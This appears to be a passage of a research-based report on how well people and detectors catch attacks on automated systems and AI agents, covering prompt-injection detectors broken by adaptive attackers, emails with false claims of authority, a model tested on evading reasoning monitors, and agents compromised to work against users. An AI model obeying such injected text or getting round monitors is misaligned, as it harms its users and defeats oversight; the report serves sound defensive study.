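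About 168 alerts remain, of which 4.6% are real. The reviewer has greatly reduced the number of alerts, and the company could hardly have suspended an agent 1,010 times a day. But she has also wrongly dismissed about two of the day's detected attacks, some twenty times as many as the detector missed. A second reviewer with the same error rates, whose mistakes were unrelated to hers, would reduce the 168 alerts to about 32 and raise the real share to 19%, but only six of the day's ten attacks would remain among them.

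People in this position may do worse than the borrowed rates suggest. Axelsson expected that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would learn to ignore every alarm, even if there were few enough to investigate.

The reviewer cannot catch an attack that the detector missed, because it never reaches her. The share of attacks that the two catch together is therefore the detector's rate multiplied by hers, here 0.99 × 0.78, or about 77%. If the detector flagged only half of the attempts at a new kind of attack, even a flawless reviewer would catch no more than half.

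A person who watches independently can catch what the detector missed, but nobody can watch everything this way. Examining a day's 1,000,000 events for five minutes each would take about 83,000 hours. If the person wrongly suspected 16% of harmless events, the same rate at which the reviewer fails to dismiss false alarms, they would also raise about 160,000 false alarms. Independent watching is practical only where there is much less to look at, as with a tank's water level, a user's own correspondence or a random sample of an agent's actions.

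### When the detector and the overseer miss the same attacks

An independent overseer helps most when she catches the attacks that the detector misses. Let a be the share of attacks that the detector misses and b the share that the overseer misses. If their misses are unrelated, both miss a given attack with probability ab. Often the misses are related, because an attack that is hard for one to recognise is also hard for the other. The correlation r between their misses is zero when they are unrelated and positive when they tend to coincide.

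To include r, score each miss as 1 and each catch as 0. The product of the two scores is 1 only if both miss, so the average product is the share of attacks that both miss. By the definition of correlation, this average equals ab plus r times the standard deviations of the two scores, which are √(a(1 − a)) and √(b(1 − b)). Therefore:

P(both miss) = ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

Suppose the detector misses 10% of attacks and the overseer misses 22%. If their misses are uncorrelated, 2.2% of attacks get past both. If the correlation is 0.5, 8.4% do, almost four times as many, even though the individual miss rates have not changed. Of the attacks the detector misses, the overseer catches 78% if the misses are uncorrelated but only 16% if the correlation is 0.5. At a correlation of about 0.63, the highest possible with these miss rates, she catches none of them.

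Greater vigilance makes up for only part of this. If the overseer halved her miss rate to 11% while the correlation stayed at 0.5, she and the detector would still both miss 5.8% of attacks, well above the 2.2% they would both miss at her original rate with no correlation. Giving her an independent channel, such as the water tank's second gauge, can therefore help more than training her to look harder at the information the detector already uses.

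The formula cannot predict r for a particular organisation. To estimate it, the organisation would have to stage attacks, have the detector and the overseer judge each one separately, and count how many both missed. Even a careful estimate would hold only for that mix of attacks. An attacker who found an attack that both miss could use it every time, and the average miss rates would be a poor measure of the danger.

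### When normal behaviour changes

The calculations so far assume that the detector's error rates are fixed, but in practice they change with the system and its surroundings. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson described this problem early on in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), a paper on using machine learning to detect network intrusions. They pointed out that ordinary network traffic varies far more than people expect, even over short periods, so it is hard for software to establish a stable baseline of what is normal. They also argued that machine learning is better at finding activity similar to what it has seen than at recognising activity that does not belong.

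The same difficulty arises when a company gives its email assistant access to the staff calendar. The assistant suddenly takes thousands of harmless actions that are not in the detector's baseline. If the false-alarm rate in the worked example rose from 0.1% to 0.2%, overseers would have 1,000 more alerts and 83 more hours of work a day, with no increase in attacks. They might raise the alert threshold to cope, and then miss more attacks.

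Developers can update the baseline by retraining the detector on recent behaviour, but as with retraining any other model, the detector could learn from an attacker's data. Axelsson already mentioned that an attacker could teach a detector that illegitimate activity is normal.

A detector can also miss more attacks as they change. When Piet and colleagues trained a detector on the first month of their data and did not update it, the share of attacks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. Retraining weekly prevented most of this increase, but it worked because the jailbreaks in their data evolved slowly. A detector that labels its own training data may label a completely unfamiliar attack as harmless and then be trained on that wrong label.

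For unfamiliar jailbreaks, the team built another monitor that checks whether a suspicious prompt makes a model answer questions already known to be harmful. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for the retrained detector, but it found some new kinds of attack that the retrained detector missed. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to show human analysts possible new threats that the main detector let through. If there were a million events a day, a 1% false-alarm rate would also send them about 10,000 harmless events a day.

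A test can hide such weaknesses if its examples resemble the training data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026), of the security company Zenity, trained classifiers to distinguish attacks from harmless prompts, using 18 collections of examples. The usual test holds back some examples from every collection. Fomin compared it with a stricter test that holds back an entire collection, so the classifier has seen nothing from that source. The measure was AUC (also written AUROC), the probability that a classifier rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Across four language models, the usual test gave values 0.08 to 0.165 higher than the stricter one. Fomin found that this was partly because the classifiers had learned peculiarities of a collection instead of features that attacks share.

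Axelsson had described a similar pattern in an evaluation of intrusion detectors for DARPA, the US military research agency. Detection rates fell sharply for unknown attacks. False alarms did not rise correspondingly, but he suspected this was because the evaluators had changed the attacks but not the background traffic. If so, the evaluation could not show how the detectors would respond to new but harmless traffic.

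Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, tested seven detectors on prompts built like injections but without malicious intent. In an office, such a text might be a security bulletin that quotes a planted instruction as a warning. They tried every threshold for the detectors they had trained themselves, but none of these detectors could reach an F1 score of 0.95 while flagging no more than 10% of the harmless look-alikes. (The F1 score is high only if a detector catches most attacks and most of its alerts are real.) The look-alikes were deliberately difficult, so 10% is not an estimate of the false-alarm rate for everyday mail. But a security department receives a lot of text like this, and its staff are also the people most likely to review the alerts. Shire and Kim left open whether training on more closely matched examples would let a detector meet both targets.

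### Attackers who know about the detector

An adaptive attacker tries to fool the detector, unlike a company that changes its software. Tests that leave out such attackers can be very misleading, as researchers found with image classifiers.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten methods for detecting images that an attacker has slightly altered to make a classifier err. One method caught 98.5% of altered pictures of handwritten digits when the attack was not designed to evade it. It caught none after the attack was redesigned to do so, which required alterations only about 10% larger. Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten methods in this way, though some forced the attacker to make larger changes to simple images. On a more varied set of pictures, the method that had caught 98.5% of the altered digits had to flag 40% of ordinary images to catch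 70% of altered ones, even when the attack was not designed to evade it.

A person would usually read the altered digits correctly, as with the altered stop sign, so she could catch the classifier's wrong answer without noticing the alteration.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences for language models, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Four were detectors that screen text for signs of an attack. An automated attacker, which received each detector's verdict and confidence score and could revise its attempts, succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also held a competition with more than 500 human participants, who produced hundreds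 of successful attacks against the detectors. In a selected set of scenarios, the automated attacker succeeded in 69% and the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort this would take, so these rates do not describe everyday attacks. The rates also cannot be compared with the 0.5% to 8.5% in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, which counted every attempt, including failed ones. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful as one part of a defence, since they are fairly easy to deploy and block some unsophisticated attacks, but combining several detectors did not solve the problem.

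Many of the successful texts did not look harmful. According to Nasr and colleagues, the detectors could not have flagged them without also flagging a lot more harmless text, especially when the detectors lacked context. An overseer who reads such texts without context may not find them suspicious either, and would then miss the same ones as the detector.

The AI model itself may sometimes evade detection. OpenAI reported in 2026 that its monitors of models' written reasoning were less dependable for GPT-6 Astra than for its predecessor, based largely on tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade the monitors.

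Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian investigated what a detector can determine from a message alone. They wrote pairs of business emails that differed in only one clause. In one version, the clause claimed that the recipient's assistant already had authority to act, for example under a company policy. In the other, it made a neutral request. They counted the emails that claimed authority as attacks, because the claim is false if the user has asked only for a summary. They then ran two classifiers, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, on all 8,400 emails.

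Prompt Guard 2 achieved an AUROC of 0.59, meaning that it would rate a randomly chosen email with the claim as more suspicious than one without it 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The older Prompt Guard scored 0.43, slightly worse than guessing. Neither result measures how well the classifiers recognise ordinary injections, because the emails contained none of the typical wording that such software learns to detect. The emails also did not show whether the assistant had authority, which depends on what the user told it. A classifier that learned to flag every claim of authority would also flag the true ones.

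Giving software the missing context did not guarantee a better decision. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian told Llama 3.3 70B that the user wanted only a summary of her mail, but the model sent replies to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority and 49.8% of the neutral ones. The version trained against prompt injection replied to 88.2% and 85.1%. Both models exceeded the user's limits almost as often when an email made no false claim, so the false claims explain little of the failure.

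Claims adapted to the situation worked far more often. Against another email assistant, fixed attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time, while an automated attacker that adjusted the apparent context succeeded 96.7% of the time.

Based on such results, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that no fixed rule can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests. An attacker can always invent a circumstance that would justify the action if it were true, and a rule that rejects all such claims will also reject the genuine ones. The argument holds only if the agent cannot verify the claim when it has to decide. Software with access to a reliable record of approvals could check some claims, and a person could phone the manager who supposedly gave permission. An overseer who had only the email could not check the claim any better than the classifier could.

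## Experiments with operators and clinicians facing attacked systems

An overseer who can check a system against other evidence has an advantage over one who has only a suspicious email. Researchers have tested how well drone operators, pilots and radiologists use such evidence when someone has falsified what they see. Only the radiology experiments involved AI models. The drones and aircraft ran on conventional automation, but their operators and pilots had the same problem as the water tank's overseer, because the automation worked as designed but relied on false data.

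### Drone operators who receive a warning

A drone that navigates by satellite may fly to the wrong place if someone transmits counterfeit signals to it, an attack known as GPS spoofing. The operator's map then shows the false position the receiver calculates. Software can detect spoofing, but it misses some attacks and raises false alarms. In *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection*, Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019) proposed that operators help detect spoofing by locating the drone themselves, which they call human geo-location.

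The operator does this with the drone's camera, which is an independent channel because its picture does not pass through the GPS receiver. If the map puts the drone over a road junction and the camera shows a beach, the reported position is probably false. The method assumes that the attacker has not replaced the video as well. It also needs something recognisable on the ground, so it would be of little use over open sea.

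Researchers at Duke University tested the idea in 2018 with 36 people aged 19 to 34, half of whom had little experience of video games. After a tutorial and a practice session, each participant supervised simulated drones in two 18-minute sessions, one with three drones and six warnings of a possible attack, and the other with six drones and nine warnings. The order varied between participants so that practice or tiredness would not always affect the same session. Besides watching for attacks, participants had to steer the drones around hazards that appeared and disappeared at random, and count road intersections in the camera picture whenever a drone reached a target.

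When an attack began, the drone turned 30 to 60 degrees off course. A warning appeared 10 to 20 seconds later, as if an outside agency had detected the spoofing. The participant could then open that drone's camera, compare the view with the map and, if necessary, steer towards a landmark to make the comparison easier. Participants who concluded that the attack was real could override the drone and send it home. Seven of each participant's 15 warnings were false alarms.

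Participants recognised 78% of the real attacks and 84% of the false alarms. They missed the other 22% of the attacks, which the warnings had pointed out, and treated the other 16% of the false alarms as real. The researchers call the missed attacks "false positives" and the mistakenly accepted alarms "false negatives", which reverses common usage.

Participants had no formal training in the skill, but in 47 of the 72 sessions they reached at least 80% correct detection. However, 12 participants lost at least one drone to the simulated attacker. Doubling the number of drones had no significant effect on how well people judged the warnings, but average damage from hazards rose from 9.6 to 31.4 on the simulator's scale. Participants seem to have kept up the security checks while their flying got worse, which an organisation would miss if it measured only how many attacks its overseers caught.

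People who took longer over their decisions were right less often. This correlation does not show that hurrying would help, because difficult cases may take longer, but the researchers read it as a reason to encourage early detection. Participants with more gaming experience did better, and the only two who played daily identified every attack correctly. The choice of landmark may also matter. Decisions based on distinctive road patterns were correct 86.1% of the time, compared with about 80% for buildings and coastlines.

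Zhu and colleagues (2019) used a hidden Markov model to analyse how operators went about the task. This statistical method infers a person's unobserved state, such as their current goal, from the sequence of their actions. They found two dominant strategies for detecting an attack, with no significant difference in how often they led to a correct detection. The study had so few participants that it could easily have missed a modest difference, but the result gives trainers no reason to insist on one strategy.

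All these figures describe what people did after a warning. The Duke team deliberately left out two known human weaknesses, that people overlook changes in a scene and that their attention declines over time, because a clear signal preceded every decision. The experiment tested whether operators can review alerts, not whether they would notice an attack unprompted. Without a warning, an operator busy counting intersections on another drone might never have opened the right camera. The attacks were also fairly obvious once someone looked. People can distinguish directions that differ by about two degrees, so a turn of 30 degrees or more creates a large mismatch between the picture and the map.

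### Pilots who receive no warning

*GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (Durieux, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) tested how pilots respond to false flight data when no alarm sounds. Thirty student pilots at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University in Florida each flew three short flights in a simulated Cessna 172, a small single-engine aircraft. Partway through each flight, the simulator began to show false navigation or speed data. Seven of the students had no licence, 14 had a private licence and nine had a commercial licence or an instructor's rating.

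Some source of correct information remained in every flight. On the first flight, false guidance led towards the wrong airport, but a moving map still showed the aircraft's true path. On the second, an approach in bad weather, the guidance led towards the wrong one of two parallel runways and the displayed speed was too high. The students could not check this by looking outside, but a separate airspeed indicator and the engine instruments contradicted the display. On the third, the displayed speed dropped to zero shortly after take-off, although the engine was running normally.

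The students took 46.7 seconds on average to respond. Beginners averaged 52.3 seconds, the middle group 46.9 and the most experienced group 42.0. At the roughly 100 knots planned for the first flight, an aircraft covers about 2.5 kilometres in 46.7 seconds. Flying that far before responding may be harmless at cruising height but dangerous on an approach in cloud.

Students who responded to the anomaly had not necessarily recognised an attack. According to Durieux and colleagues, all 30 appeared to assume at first that a radio or navigation instrument had failed. The reaction times therefore measure only how quickly students noticed a problem, not whether they identified its cause. The more experienced students were more likely to call on the radio when unsure, and they handled the situations better overall. Some students followed the false guidance or began the wrong emergency procedure.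 Others got into danger by flying too low, losing so much speed that they risked a stall, or diving steeply to regain speed.

The wrong diagnosis was understandable, because aircraft normally measure airspeed from air pressure, not GPS, and a pilot whose displayed airspeed falls to zero has good reason to suspect the instrument. Believing in a fault can also lead to the right action, since a pilot who thinks her GPS receiver has broken will stop using it and so avoid the false signals. But she will not warn other aircraft that someone is transmitting those signals, and she may trust the receiver again once it seems to have recovered. If she suspects the engine instead, the emergency procedure may put her in danger.

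Durieux and colleagues call the study preliminary and acknowledge many weaknesses. The sample was small and the three groups were unequal in size. The equipment could not falsify the moving map, so participants had a clue that a more thorough attack might have removed. There was no proper eye tracker, so a researcher watched the students' eyes and timed their gaze with a stopwatch. One analyst classified the students' mistakes as signs of confirmation bias, overconfidence and other biases, using unvalidated categories. Some students took risks they would be very unlikely to take in a real aircraft. The experiment also excluded alarms, backup navigation and air traffic control, which might have helped the students.

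Two further problems make the results harder to apply to ordinary flying. The students had answered questions about GPS and its risks before they flew, which may have made them more suspicious. Every flight also included an attack, so the study could not measure how often the same students would have suspected a fault or an attack while all their instruments were working.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *A View from the Cockpit* (2020), Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues recruited 30 professional pilots who were or had recently been qualified to fly the Airbus A320, a common short-haul airliner. After a practice flight, each pilot flew three flights of about half an hour, and a simulated attack affected a different safety system each time.

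The attack on the landing guidance is the closest to GPS spoofing, because it set off no alarm. False signals led the aircraft towards a point too far along the runway. However, the pilots could also see lights beside the runway, whose colours show whether an approaching aircraft is at the right height. These lights are a channel independent of the radio signals that the attacker imitated. Four pilots saw that they were too high, corrected their course and landed. The other 26 broke off the approach at an average height of 930 feet, little more than a minute before touchdown. Many said that everything had seemed normal until the lights came into view.

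All 30 had therefore noticed a problem in time, but some could diagnose it more precisely than others. Eight of the 26 worked out that only the vertical guidance was wrong and used the sideways guidance for their next approach. Eleven could not locate the problem precisely and abandoned the landing system altogether. Most of the others landed by eye. All these choices were safe in the experiment's good conditions. In fog, the lights would have appeared much later, and a pilot short of fuel might have had only one more attempt.

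The attacks on the two other systems caused false alarms. One system warns pilots that they are about to hit the ground. When it sounded during the approach, 20 pilots climbed away at once, as their training requires. Ten landed anyway, seven of them because they recognised the alarm as false. By the end, 12 of the 30 had switched the system off. The other system gives instructions to climb or descend to avoid a collision. It reacted repeatedly to aircraft that did not exist, and pilots obeyed an average of 4.5 instructions before they turned down its alert level. Eventually 26 pilots did so, and 11 of these switched the system off entirely.

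Most of the pilots realised that the approaching aircraft were not real. Some said they received an instruction to avoid a collision once a year at most, so a rapid series of them was suspicious. Others relied on air traffic control, which could not see the aircraft either. But the pilots had no checklist for false collision warnings, and they had to follow the system's instructions as long as it was fully on. Switching it off ended the distraction but also removed their protection against a real collision. An attacker can therefore put a safety system out of action even when the operator recognises that the alarms are false.

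Smith and colleagues conclude that it is unrealistic to rely on people to close the gap between safety and security. Pilots train thoroughly for faults, and this training helped them keep the aircraft safe in every flight. It helped less with diagnosis, because the attacks resembled faults without the usual indications of failure. The team recommends adding attacks to simulator training, and 28 of the 30 pilots agreed that this could be valuable, though they said so to the experimenter who had just run the sessions. Some of the pilots warned that careless training could teach pilots to distrust equipment that is working properly.

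The professionals probably performed better than they would have on an ordinary working day, because they knew the study concerned cyber attacks on aircraft, though not which attacks or when. Smith and colleagues accept that the pilots' reactions may represent a best case. But the pilots also flew without a co-pilot and with unfamiliar controls, and 26 of the 30 felt somewhat or heavily limited by the set-up. The differences between the professionals and the student pilots cannot be attributed to experience alone, because the attacks, weather, instruments and advance information also differed.

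### Radiologists and altered images

In medicine, the independent check is often the expert's own judgement of the image. Suppose an attacker adds a faint pattern to a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, which causes a diagnostic model to classify healthy tissue as cancerous. The radiologist still sees healthy tissue, so she can catch the model's error without noticing the pattern, like the driver who reads an altered stop sign correctly.

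The problem is different if the attacker adds a tumour to the image or removes one. The model may interpret the image correctly and still give the wrong diagnosis for the patient, just as the water tank's controller responded correctly to a false level. A radiologist may agree with the model because she is reading the same falsified image. To discover the attack, she has to spot signs of tampering in the image or consult other evidence, such as the patient's earlier scans, a biopsy result or examination notes.

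In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) tested this harder kind of attack. They trained a model on mammograms from the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center to separate cancer cases from negative ones. They then altered the test images with a generative adversarial network, in which one model learns to produce convincing fakes by training against another that learns to tell them from real images. The alterations inserted cancerous tissue into negative images or removed it from images of patients with cancer.

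The diagnostic model classified 363 of the original test images correctly, but it misdiagnosed 251 of them (69.1%) after they were altered. Removing cancer succeeded more often than adding it. The model missed the disease in 42 of the 44 cases from which the attack had removed it, and reported cancer in 209 of the 319 cases to which the attack had added it. Removing cancer could also do more harm, because a missed cancer may delay treatment.

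Five breast-imaging radiologists then judged whether images were real. They first looked at two sets of real mammograms to get used to the format, then at 436 images, half of them altered. They did not have to make a diagnosis and could answer that they were unsure. Each identified between 29% and 71% of the altered images, and length of experience did not seem to explain the differences.

Next came a teaching session. Each radiologist studied 100 examples that showed a real image, its altered version and the difference between the two side by side, without any explanation. She then judged 440 new images, again half of them altered. The results varied a good deal from one person to another:

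| Radiologist | Years in breast imaging | Altered images identified, before and after teaching | Real images recognised, before and after teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 29%, 30% | 94%, 85% |
| 2 | 13 | 51%, 65% | 65%, 49% |
| 3 | 12 | 35%, 51% | 100%, 97% |
| 4 | 7 | 71%, 70% | 94%, 95% |
| 5 | under 1 | 44%, 27% | 61%, 65% |

Two radiologists identified more altered images after the session, one identified fewer and two hardly changed. One of the two improvements is doubtful, because Radiologist 2 caught 14 percentage points more of the altered images but also rejected 16 points more of the real ones (right-hand column). She had become more suspicious without getting better at telling them apart. Only Radiologist 3 clearly learned to distinguish them. Zhou and colleagues still see promise in teaching, particularly for experienced readers, and consider some extra false alarms acceptable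 if they prevent missed attacks. They also suggest that other ways of teaching might work better than examples without explanation.

The 69.1% for the model and the 29% to 71% for the radiologists do not show how many alterations would deceive both. If their misses were unrelated, between 20% and 49% of alterations would deceive both the model and a single radiologist, depending on the radiologist. The share would be higher if they tended to miss the same alterations. Clinical practice also differs from the experiment. Radiologists at work have the patient's history and earlier images, which would make some alterations easier to find, but nobody asks them whether each mammogram is genuine, so they may never consider it.

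By 2026, general-purpose image generators could produce plausible medical images from a written request, whereas in 2021 an attacker would have needed a collection of mammograms and the skill to train a specialised model. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested two of these generators, OpenAI's gpt-image-2 and Google's gemini-3-pro-image-preview. They used findings from real radiology reports to request chest X-rays showing one of four conditions, including pneumonia and a collapsed lung. The generators made half of the images from text alone and the other half from text and a real X-ray of a healthy person, which they modified.

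Four radiologists with 4 to 20 years of experience judged the 1,280 synthetic images, mixed with 320 real ones, one at a time. They identified 45.0% of the synthetic images and recognised 92.4% of the real ones. They identified 56.1% of the synthetic images made from text alone, but only 34.0% of those made by editing a healthy person's X-ray. For edited images from the OpenAI generator, the figure was 30.2%. A generator that starts from a real image can keep the ribs, the background texture and the greyscale, and has to add only the disease. This kind of editing is also closer to what an attacker or a fraudulent claimant would want.

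When the radiologists saw an edited image they had missed beside a corresponding real X-ray, and knew that one of the two was synthetic, they identified the synthetic one 79.1% of the time for OpenAI's generator and 84.4% for Google's. Guessing would have given 50%. Individual results ranged from 61.3% to 98.4%. The edited images therefore contained visible traces, but the radiologists needed a comparison to recognise them. Wang and colleagues note that radiologists usually have no such comparison in routine work, where people assume that an image is genuine. They think visual inspection alone is unlikely to be an adequate safeguard, and recommend digital signatures and records of where each image came from.

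The study by Wang and colleagues did not test an attack on a diagnostic model or check whether the synthetic images were medically accurate. Its detection rates cannot be compared directly with those for mammograms because the images and the task were different. A more serious problem is that 80% of the images were synthetic. The radiologists did not know this proportion, but seeing so many fakes may have affected how readily they suspected the next one. In a hospital where 1% of images were synthetic, only about 6% of the images they called synthetic would be synthetic if their accuracy stayed the same, and experiments on rare events suggest that it would not.

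### When attacks are rare

Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, varied how often attacks occurred while keeping the task the same. Participants did simulated clerical work that involved 300 emails and sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails (3, 15 or 60), depending on the group. They were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Accuracy followed a logarithmic curve across the three rates, so it fell by about the same amount each time the attack rate fell by the same factor. If that pattern holds generally, a fall in the attack rate from 2% to 1% would reduce accuracy about as much as a fall from 20% to 10%.

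Besides flooding overseers with false alarms, a low base rate can make their own judgement less accurate. Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox": as an automated filter improves, the attacks that reach a person become rarer, and she becomes more likely to miss each one. They add that an adversary could exploit this by deliberately making attacks rare. A filter can still reduce the number of attacks that succeed, even if she misses a larger proportion of those that reach her. If it cuts the attacks reaching her from 60 to 3 and she misses all three, three succeed, compared with six if she had faced all 60 and missed 10% of them. But a company with a good filter cannot assume that its staff will catch the remaining attacks as reliably as they would catch common ones.

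The same effect appears in searches for tumours and weapons, where psychologists have studied it for much longer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage-screening task in which the share of targets people missed was four times as high when targets appeared in 1% of the images as when they appeared in 50%. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people may miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of the images or fewer. Training and experience do not remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in radiologists, airport security officers and drivers looking out for hazards.

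Part of the explanation is that people who almost never find a weapon require more evidence before reporting one, so they catch fewer weapons but also raise fewer false alarms. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* adds that they decide more quickly that a bag contains no threat and look directly at fewer of the objects in it. They may therefore miss a rare target either because they never looked at it or because they saw it and dismissed it. The administrator who reads the email assistant's action log could make either mistake.

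Remedies that seem obvious have had little success. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises experiments in which researchers made people search more slowly, had them search in pairs and tried several other changes. People found more rare targets only when researchers inserted short bursts in which targets were common and participants learned whether they had been right, but this also produced more false alarms. The failure of joint searching should concern organisations that rely on a second reviewer, although searching together is not the same as judging separately.

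Rarity does not always have this effect. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports an experiment in which even novices missed rare lesions no more often than common ones. This may be because the task was fairly easy and participants made few errors of any kind. An attack with obvious symptoms, such as an airspeed of zero, might likewise be hard to miss even if it rarely happens.

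Most experiments on rare targets also differ from live monitoring. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a screener can look at an image for as long as she wants, whereas someone on watch has to catch a signal before it disappears. Older vigilance research of the kind Bainbridge cited found that people on watch also miss rare signals. An administrator reviewing yesterday's log resembles the screener, while an operator watching drones in flight is closer to a person on watch.

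Attacks were common in all the studies of operators and clinicians. Eight of the 15 warnings in the Duke experiment were real, half of the mammograms in the detection test were altered, most of the chest X-rays were synthetic, and every test flight in the two pilot studies included an attack. By comparison, cancer occurs in only three or four of every 1,000 women screened in North America. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of real targets in airport baggage checks well below 1% too. Attacks on a particular hospital or aircraft may be rarer still.

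The detection rates in these studies are therefore probably higher than the same people would achieve at work. This applies to the Duke figures too, even though a warning preceded each decision, because a reviewer's performance depends on the proportion of her warnings that are real. If only 1% were real, as among the 1,010 daily alerts in the worked example, she would probably recognise fewer than 78% of the attacks. She might also dismiss more than 84% of the false alarms, since people who rarely find a target raise fewer false alarms. No one can calculate the size of either change from the drone experiment, because it kept the proportion of real warnings close to half.

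For pilots, the main difficulty may be surprise. Nobody in the cockpit could miss a false ground alarm, but Smith and colleagues cite studies in which pilots struggled to carry out even familiar procedures when a stall came unexpectedly. Participants in a study of cyber attacks expect something to go wrong, especially after the first attack, unlike a crew that has made many uneventful landings.

Researchers make attacks this frequent to keep the number of trials manageable. *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load*, a study of how people recognise fraudulent emails, used equal numbers of fraudulent and genuine messages, told participants the purpose beforehand and gave them unlimited time. According to its limitations section, all three choices make the results less realistic, but a realistic base rate would require participants to judge far more emails. At a base rate of 1%, a person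 would have to read 5,000 emails to encounter 50 attacks, which would take about 14 hours even at ten seconds per email.

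## Experiments with people supervising AI agents

The airline pilots who caught the false landing signals could compare them with lights beside the runway. People who supervise an AI agent often have less to check its work against. They see its answer, perhaps a running list of its steps, and the documents it used if they take the time to open them. Three recent experiments tested how well people supervise agents under these conditions. The agents were under attack in one, sometimes wrote faulty code in another, and used manipulative websites in the third.

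### Agents turned against their users

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, recruited 303 people through an online platform to complete realistic tasks with AI agents. The nine tasks included choosing a job candidate from a set of CVs, producing a medical report, answering email and comparing ways to travel. Each participant did three of them in a session of about 40 minutes. In every task, the researchers had compromised the agent so that it worked against the participant. For example, it might favour the wrong candidate, leak private information or recommend malicious software.

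Half of the participants used language models every day, and 39% worked in IT or another technical job. Before the tasks, 76% said they often or always checked what AI systems produced, and 75% were confident that they could spot problems.

The researchers later asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in each task. They counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing, then checked whether the participant could describe what had gone wrong. Among participants who had seen only a general notice at the start, the noticing rate was 8.6%, and 2.7% correctly identified the attack.

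Li and colleagues describe the 8.6% as a share of participants, but their results add up only if it is a share of tasks. Over the whole experiment, 85 of the 303 participants (28%) noticed something in at least one of their three tasks. That is a better result, but it includes people who saw stronger warnings.

Even 8.6% may be too high. Every task contained an attack, so nobody knows how often the same people would have answered "unsure" about an honest agent's work. The sample questionnaire also reveals the manipulation soon after the question about whether the participant noticed anything, which could have made people more suspicious when answering about their other tasks.

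Participants noticed far more attacks when the agent's work did not match their expectations (24.3%, compared with 6.9% when it did). Those who put little trust in the agent's work during the task also noticed more attacks than those who trusted it more, by a similar margin. However, the researchers collected these ratings after the task. Someone who had spotted an oddity would naturally rate the work as less consistent and less trustworthy, so noticing the attack may have caused the low ratings, rather than the reverse.

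Attitudes that participants reported beforehand are better evidence on this point, but most of them predicted little. Participants who were confident or said they checked AI output frequently noticed no more attacks than others. Those who had heard of or experienced problems with AI systems, or were unsure whether they had, had a somewhat higher noticing rate (9.5% compared with 5.0%). People who noticed at least one attack had started with slightly less trust in AI, but noticing rates did not differ between high-trust and low-trust participants.

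Technical expertise gave participants no visible advantage either. With the general notice, participants with advanced IT or coding skills noticed 6.8% of attacks, and everyone else noticed 9.6%. Li and colleagues call this an "Expert's Paradox" and suggest that experts concentrate on the quality of an agent's work and take for granted how it was produced. The explanation is plausible, but chance could easily produce a gap of about three percentage points in groups of this size.

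### Passive notices, reminders and interrupting alerts

Each participant saw one of three warnings. The passive notice appeared once, at the beginning, like a cookie banner. The persistent reminder was a small icon and message beside every reply from the agent. The interrupting alert was a dialog box that opened when the agent produced suspicious output, and participants had to acknowledge it before continuing.

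Participants noticed 8.6% of attacks with the passive notice, 20.0% with the persistent reminder and 25.0% with the interrupting alert. Correct identification rose from 2.7% with the passive notice to 17.2% with the alert. Only 24% of the people who received the passive notice registered it. The experiment had no group without a warning, so it cannot show whether a passive notice is better than none.

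The interrupting alert worked best, but people still missed three-quarters of the attacks after it stopped their work. The drone operators in the Duke experiment, who could check each warning against a camera picture, did much better. The users of the AI agents could close the dialog box and carry on with a task they wanted to finish.

The alert also helped more on some tasks than others. For cover letters, noticing rose from 6.3% with the passive notice to 40% with the alert, and for web searches from 9.8% to 50%. For travel bookings it rose only from 7.9% to 15%, and for email from 9.3% to 15%. Li and colleagues attribute this to the effort of checking. Rereading a letter takes a minute, but verifying a travel comparison requires looking up prices and working through the details. Each alert figure is probably based on only about 20 people, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern.

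People who missed the attack often trusted AI agents more afterwards, especially if they had seen the reminder or the alert. One IT professional said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". These participants apparently took the warning as a sign that somebody was looking after security, so they felt safer even though they had just missed an attack.

An organisation that wants to copy the interrupting alert would need software to detect when to show it. The experimenters knew where the attacks were, but a real detector would miss some and interrupt people over harmless output. The experiment included no harmless tasks, so it could not measure how quickly people would start dismissing the alert. Inconsistent reporting of group sizes also weakens the comparison of warnings. The paper's description of the method gives about 100 people per group, but its results tables list 183 with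 the passive notice and 60 in each of the other groups.

### Programmers who check an agent's code

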